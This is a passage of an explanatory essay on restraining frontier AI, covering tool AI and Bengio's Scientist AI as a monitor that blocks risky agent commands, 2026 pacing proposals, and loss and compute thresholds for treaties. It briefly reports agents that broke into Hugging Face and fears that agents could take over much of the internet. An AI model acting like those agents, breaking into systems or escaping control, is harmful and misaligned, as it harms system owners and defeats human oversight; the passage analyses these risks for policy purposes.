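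Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge at any given time might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting another decade. Carlsmith agrees that giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake, but doubts that any agreement could be enforced well enough to make that happen. An agreement too weak to stop secret projects is unlikely to stop AI permanently. Some of the dangers on Bostrom's list come from weak enforcement and others from strong enforcement, so they can't simply be added together.

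### Getting the benefits without superintelligent agents

People give up less by holding back if weaker or narrower AI can provide most of what they want. Carlsmith discusses a 2025 proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre to avoid building AI that is at once general, autonomous and highly capable, and to build "tool AI" instead. AlphaFold, for example, is a narrow scientific tool that can't plan, persuade or hack, so it couldn't take over.

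In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more general system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would suggest theories that fit the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. If it worked as intended, the system would have no goals that gaining power could help it achieve. It could also act as a check on other systems. Before an AI agent carried out a risky command, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a separate program would block the command if the chance was too high.

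Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that society could get very broad abilities from many separate AI services, each with a limited task, without combining them into one agent. To develop a drug, for instance, one service could propose molecules, another could predict side effects and a third could design experiments, while people chose what to test. No service would need a goal beyond its own task.

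Both designs are easy to undo. Anyone can turn a good enough question-answering system into an agent by asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and asking again. Companies have a strong reason to do this, because waiting for people slows the work. An AI that takes a minute over each step of a thousand-step project can finish in about 17 hours, but if a person spends an hour approving each step, the project takes six weeks of round-the-clock work. Tools can also help people who want to do harm, since an accurate answer about how a virus spreads is as useful to an attacker as to a doctor.

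Carlsmith thinks that tool AI would involve bigger sacrifices than Aguirre hopes, and that it makes more sense as a temporary stage than as a permanent arrangement. Tools don't remove the need for restraint, because somebody still has to stop everyone else from building agents. But they could make restraint easier to accept, since people who are already getting better medicines from safe AI have less reason to demand the dangerous kind.

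Enhanced human researchers are another possible substitute for superintelligent agents. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the technology, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Even then there would be few of them, and they would think at the speed of a biological brain. Running detailed copies of human brains on computers would avoid those limits, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this. AI could speed up the work, though much of it depends on slow experiments. Enhanced humans might also seek power for themselves, and they would not necessarily share other people's values.

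How much people would lose by stopping short of superintelligence depends on which benefit they care about. The middle column below gives a rough judgement, based on the evidence about each benefit in earlier sections:

| Benefit | Weakest AI that would probably be enough | Main obstacle apart from AI's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak warnings and DNA screening | Narrow tools | False alarms |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | Current systems | Slow installation of repairs |
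| Better teaching and office work | Current systems | How people use them |
| New drugs for particular diseases | Narrow tools or current systems | Clinical trials |
| Help with treaties and inspections | Roughly human-level AI | Distrust between governments |
| A century of research in ten years | Huge numbers of human-level AI researchers | Experiments and equipment |
| Automated alignment research | AI as good as the best human experts | Judging whether the work is right |
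| Reversing ageing within a decade or two | Unknown, possibly superintelligence | Tests that take decades |
| Lasting protection from all other catastrophes | Possibly superintelligence | Politics |

Most of these benefits don't seem to need superintelligence, but those in the research and alignment rows need AI that is already close to dangerous. A company with millions of human-level AI researchers could soon use them to build something much more capable, so stopping short of superintelligence would require it to decide not to. This level of capability is roughly the "sweet spot" in which Carlsmith hopes to spend as much time as possible.

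Ageing is the most important uncertain case, because the argument for accepting a large risk depends heavily on longer lives. A superintelligence might find treatments that human-level AI would miss. It would still have to show that they worked, so its advantage in the first ten years may be smaller than its greater intelligence suggests. An eighty-year-old has the most reason to care about those ten years, while a thirty-year-old could wait to see what safer systems can achieve.

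### Restraint in late 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because of the results of alignment tests. This is the clearest recent example of a company giving up a release over a bad test result. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and it already had a more advanced model that it hadn't released. Shelving a model protects the public from that model but doesn't necessarily slow work on the next one.

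In his September essay, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down without stopping, which he calls pacing. His main reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with about the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. The last step is to seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

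Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown, and a company in that position may benefit from rules that preserve its lead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal, which suggests that rivals don't see it only as a trick, although their approval required nothing of them.

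The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, was signed with President Trump on 29 September, two weeks after that essay. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord encourages the rest of the industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's work with outside evaluators.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American and Chinese governments have separately set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond to an accident even without an agreement to slow down.

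Any serious limit on AI development would require knowing what AI companies are doing, and outside evaluators could make that easier to find out. But they can't by themselves prevent a company from building a more capable system. In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would go further by requiring risk assessments, audits and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control. He still opposes a full stop, which he considers impossible and undesirable.

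### Choosing something to limit

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure progress. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developers train it further to carry out tasks. Lower loss usually means a more capable model. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) published OpenAI's figures so that companies could begin to compare their progress. He suggested that they agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them would pass until they could understand and monitor AI much better.

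Companies might also reach such a limit soon. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss, measured on the paper's logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, a company would reach a limit 0.05 below its current loss in less than four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

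Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the paper on pacing. He welcomed the idea of shared measurements and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. The paper also showed that a company's private work can be far ahead of its products. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that the charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above Anthropic's best public model.

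Companies would also have to measure loss the same way. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would fix this. The choice of text is harder to settle, because OpenAI measured its loss on its private code, which its competitors can't use.

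Computing power seems easier to measure, and many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. Such rules work less well if models can improve without much more computation. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. Anthropic once supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation in California, but most of its 2026 models fall below that threshold, including some that advanced the capability frontier. McCandlish says the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

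Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take less than 10²⁵ in about fifteen months. The same arithmetic shows how long a treaty could hold back a secret project. These are the times such a project would need to match a leader who had stopped, under different estimates of algorithmic progress:

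| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Project with 10% of the leader's computing power | Project with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| About threefold (estimate used by Carlsmith) | 27 months | 53 months |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16-fold (low estimate for catching up) | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold (high estimate for catching up) | 7 months | 13 months |

The last two rows use the range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. These rows probably overstate the danger during a pause, because companies that catch up can learn from the leader's products, while a secret project would have fewer new products to learn from and fewer computers for experiments. Many methods also help less in small training runs. In Davidson's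 hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient, so a project with few chips would miss most of the gain. However, AI that can do its own research could improve methods faster than any of these estimates.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's figures are very bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring large data centres. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and one of 10²⁵ takes about 2,900. Inspectors would be far more likely to miss the smaller project. A reply notes that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and its largest may have used more. Other companies still train on a bigger scale. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations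 for GPT-6 Astra.

AI companies need many computers even if their training runs are small. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic needs those computers to serve customers, run experiments and operate AI researchers. A secret project could perhaps train one capable model on a few thousand chips, but it would struggle to keep up with a company that was free to run millions of AI researchers and test all their ideas.

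Governments may therefore achieve more by limiting the total computing power that a company or country uses for AI research than by limiting each training run. The limit would still have to fall as algorithms improved. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are being used for, since a data centre serving customers can look the same from outside as one being used to develop the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its actions. Evaluators inside the companies could check those figures, but a treaty would need inspectors with similar access in both the United States and China.
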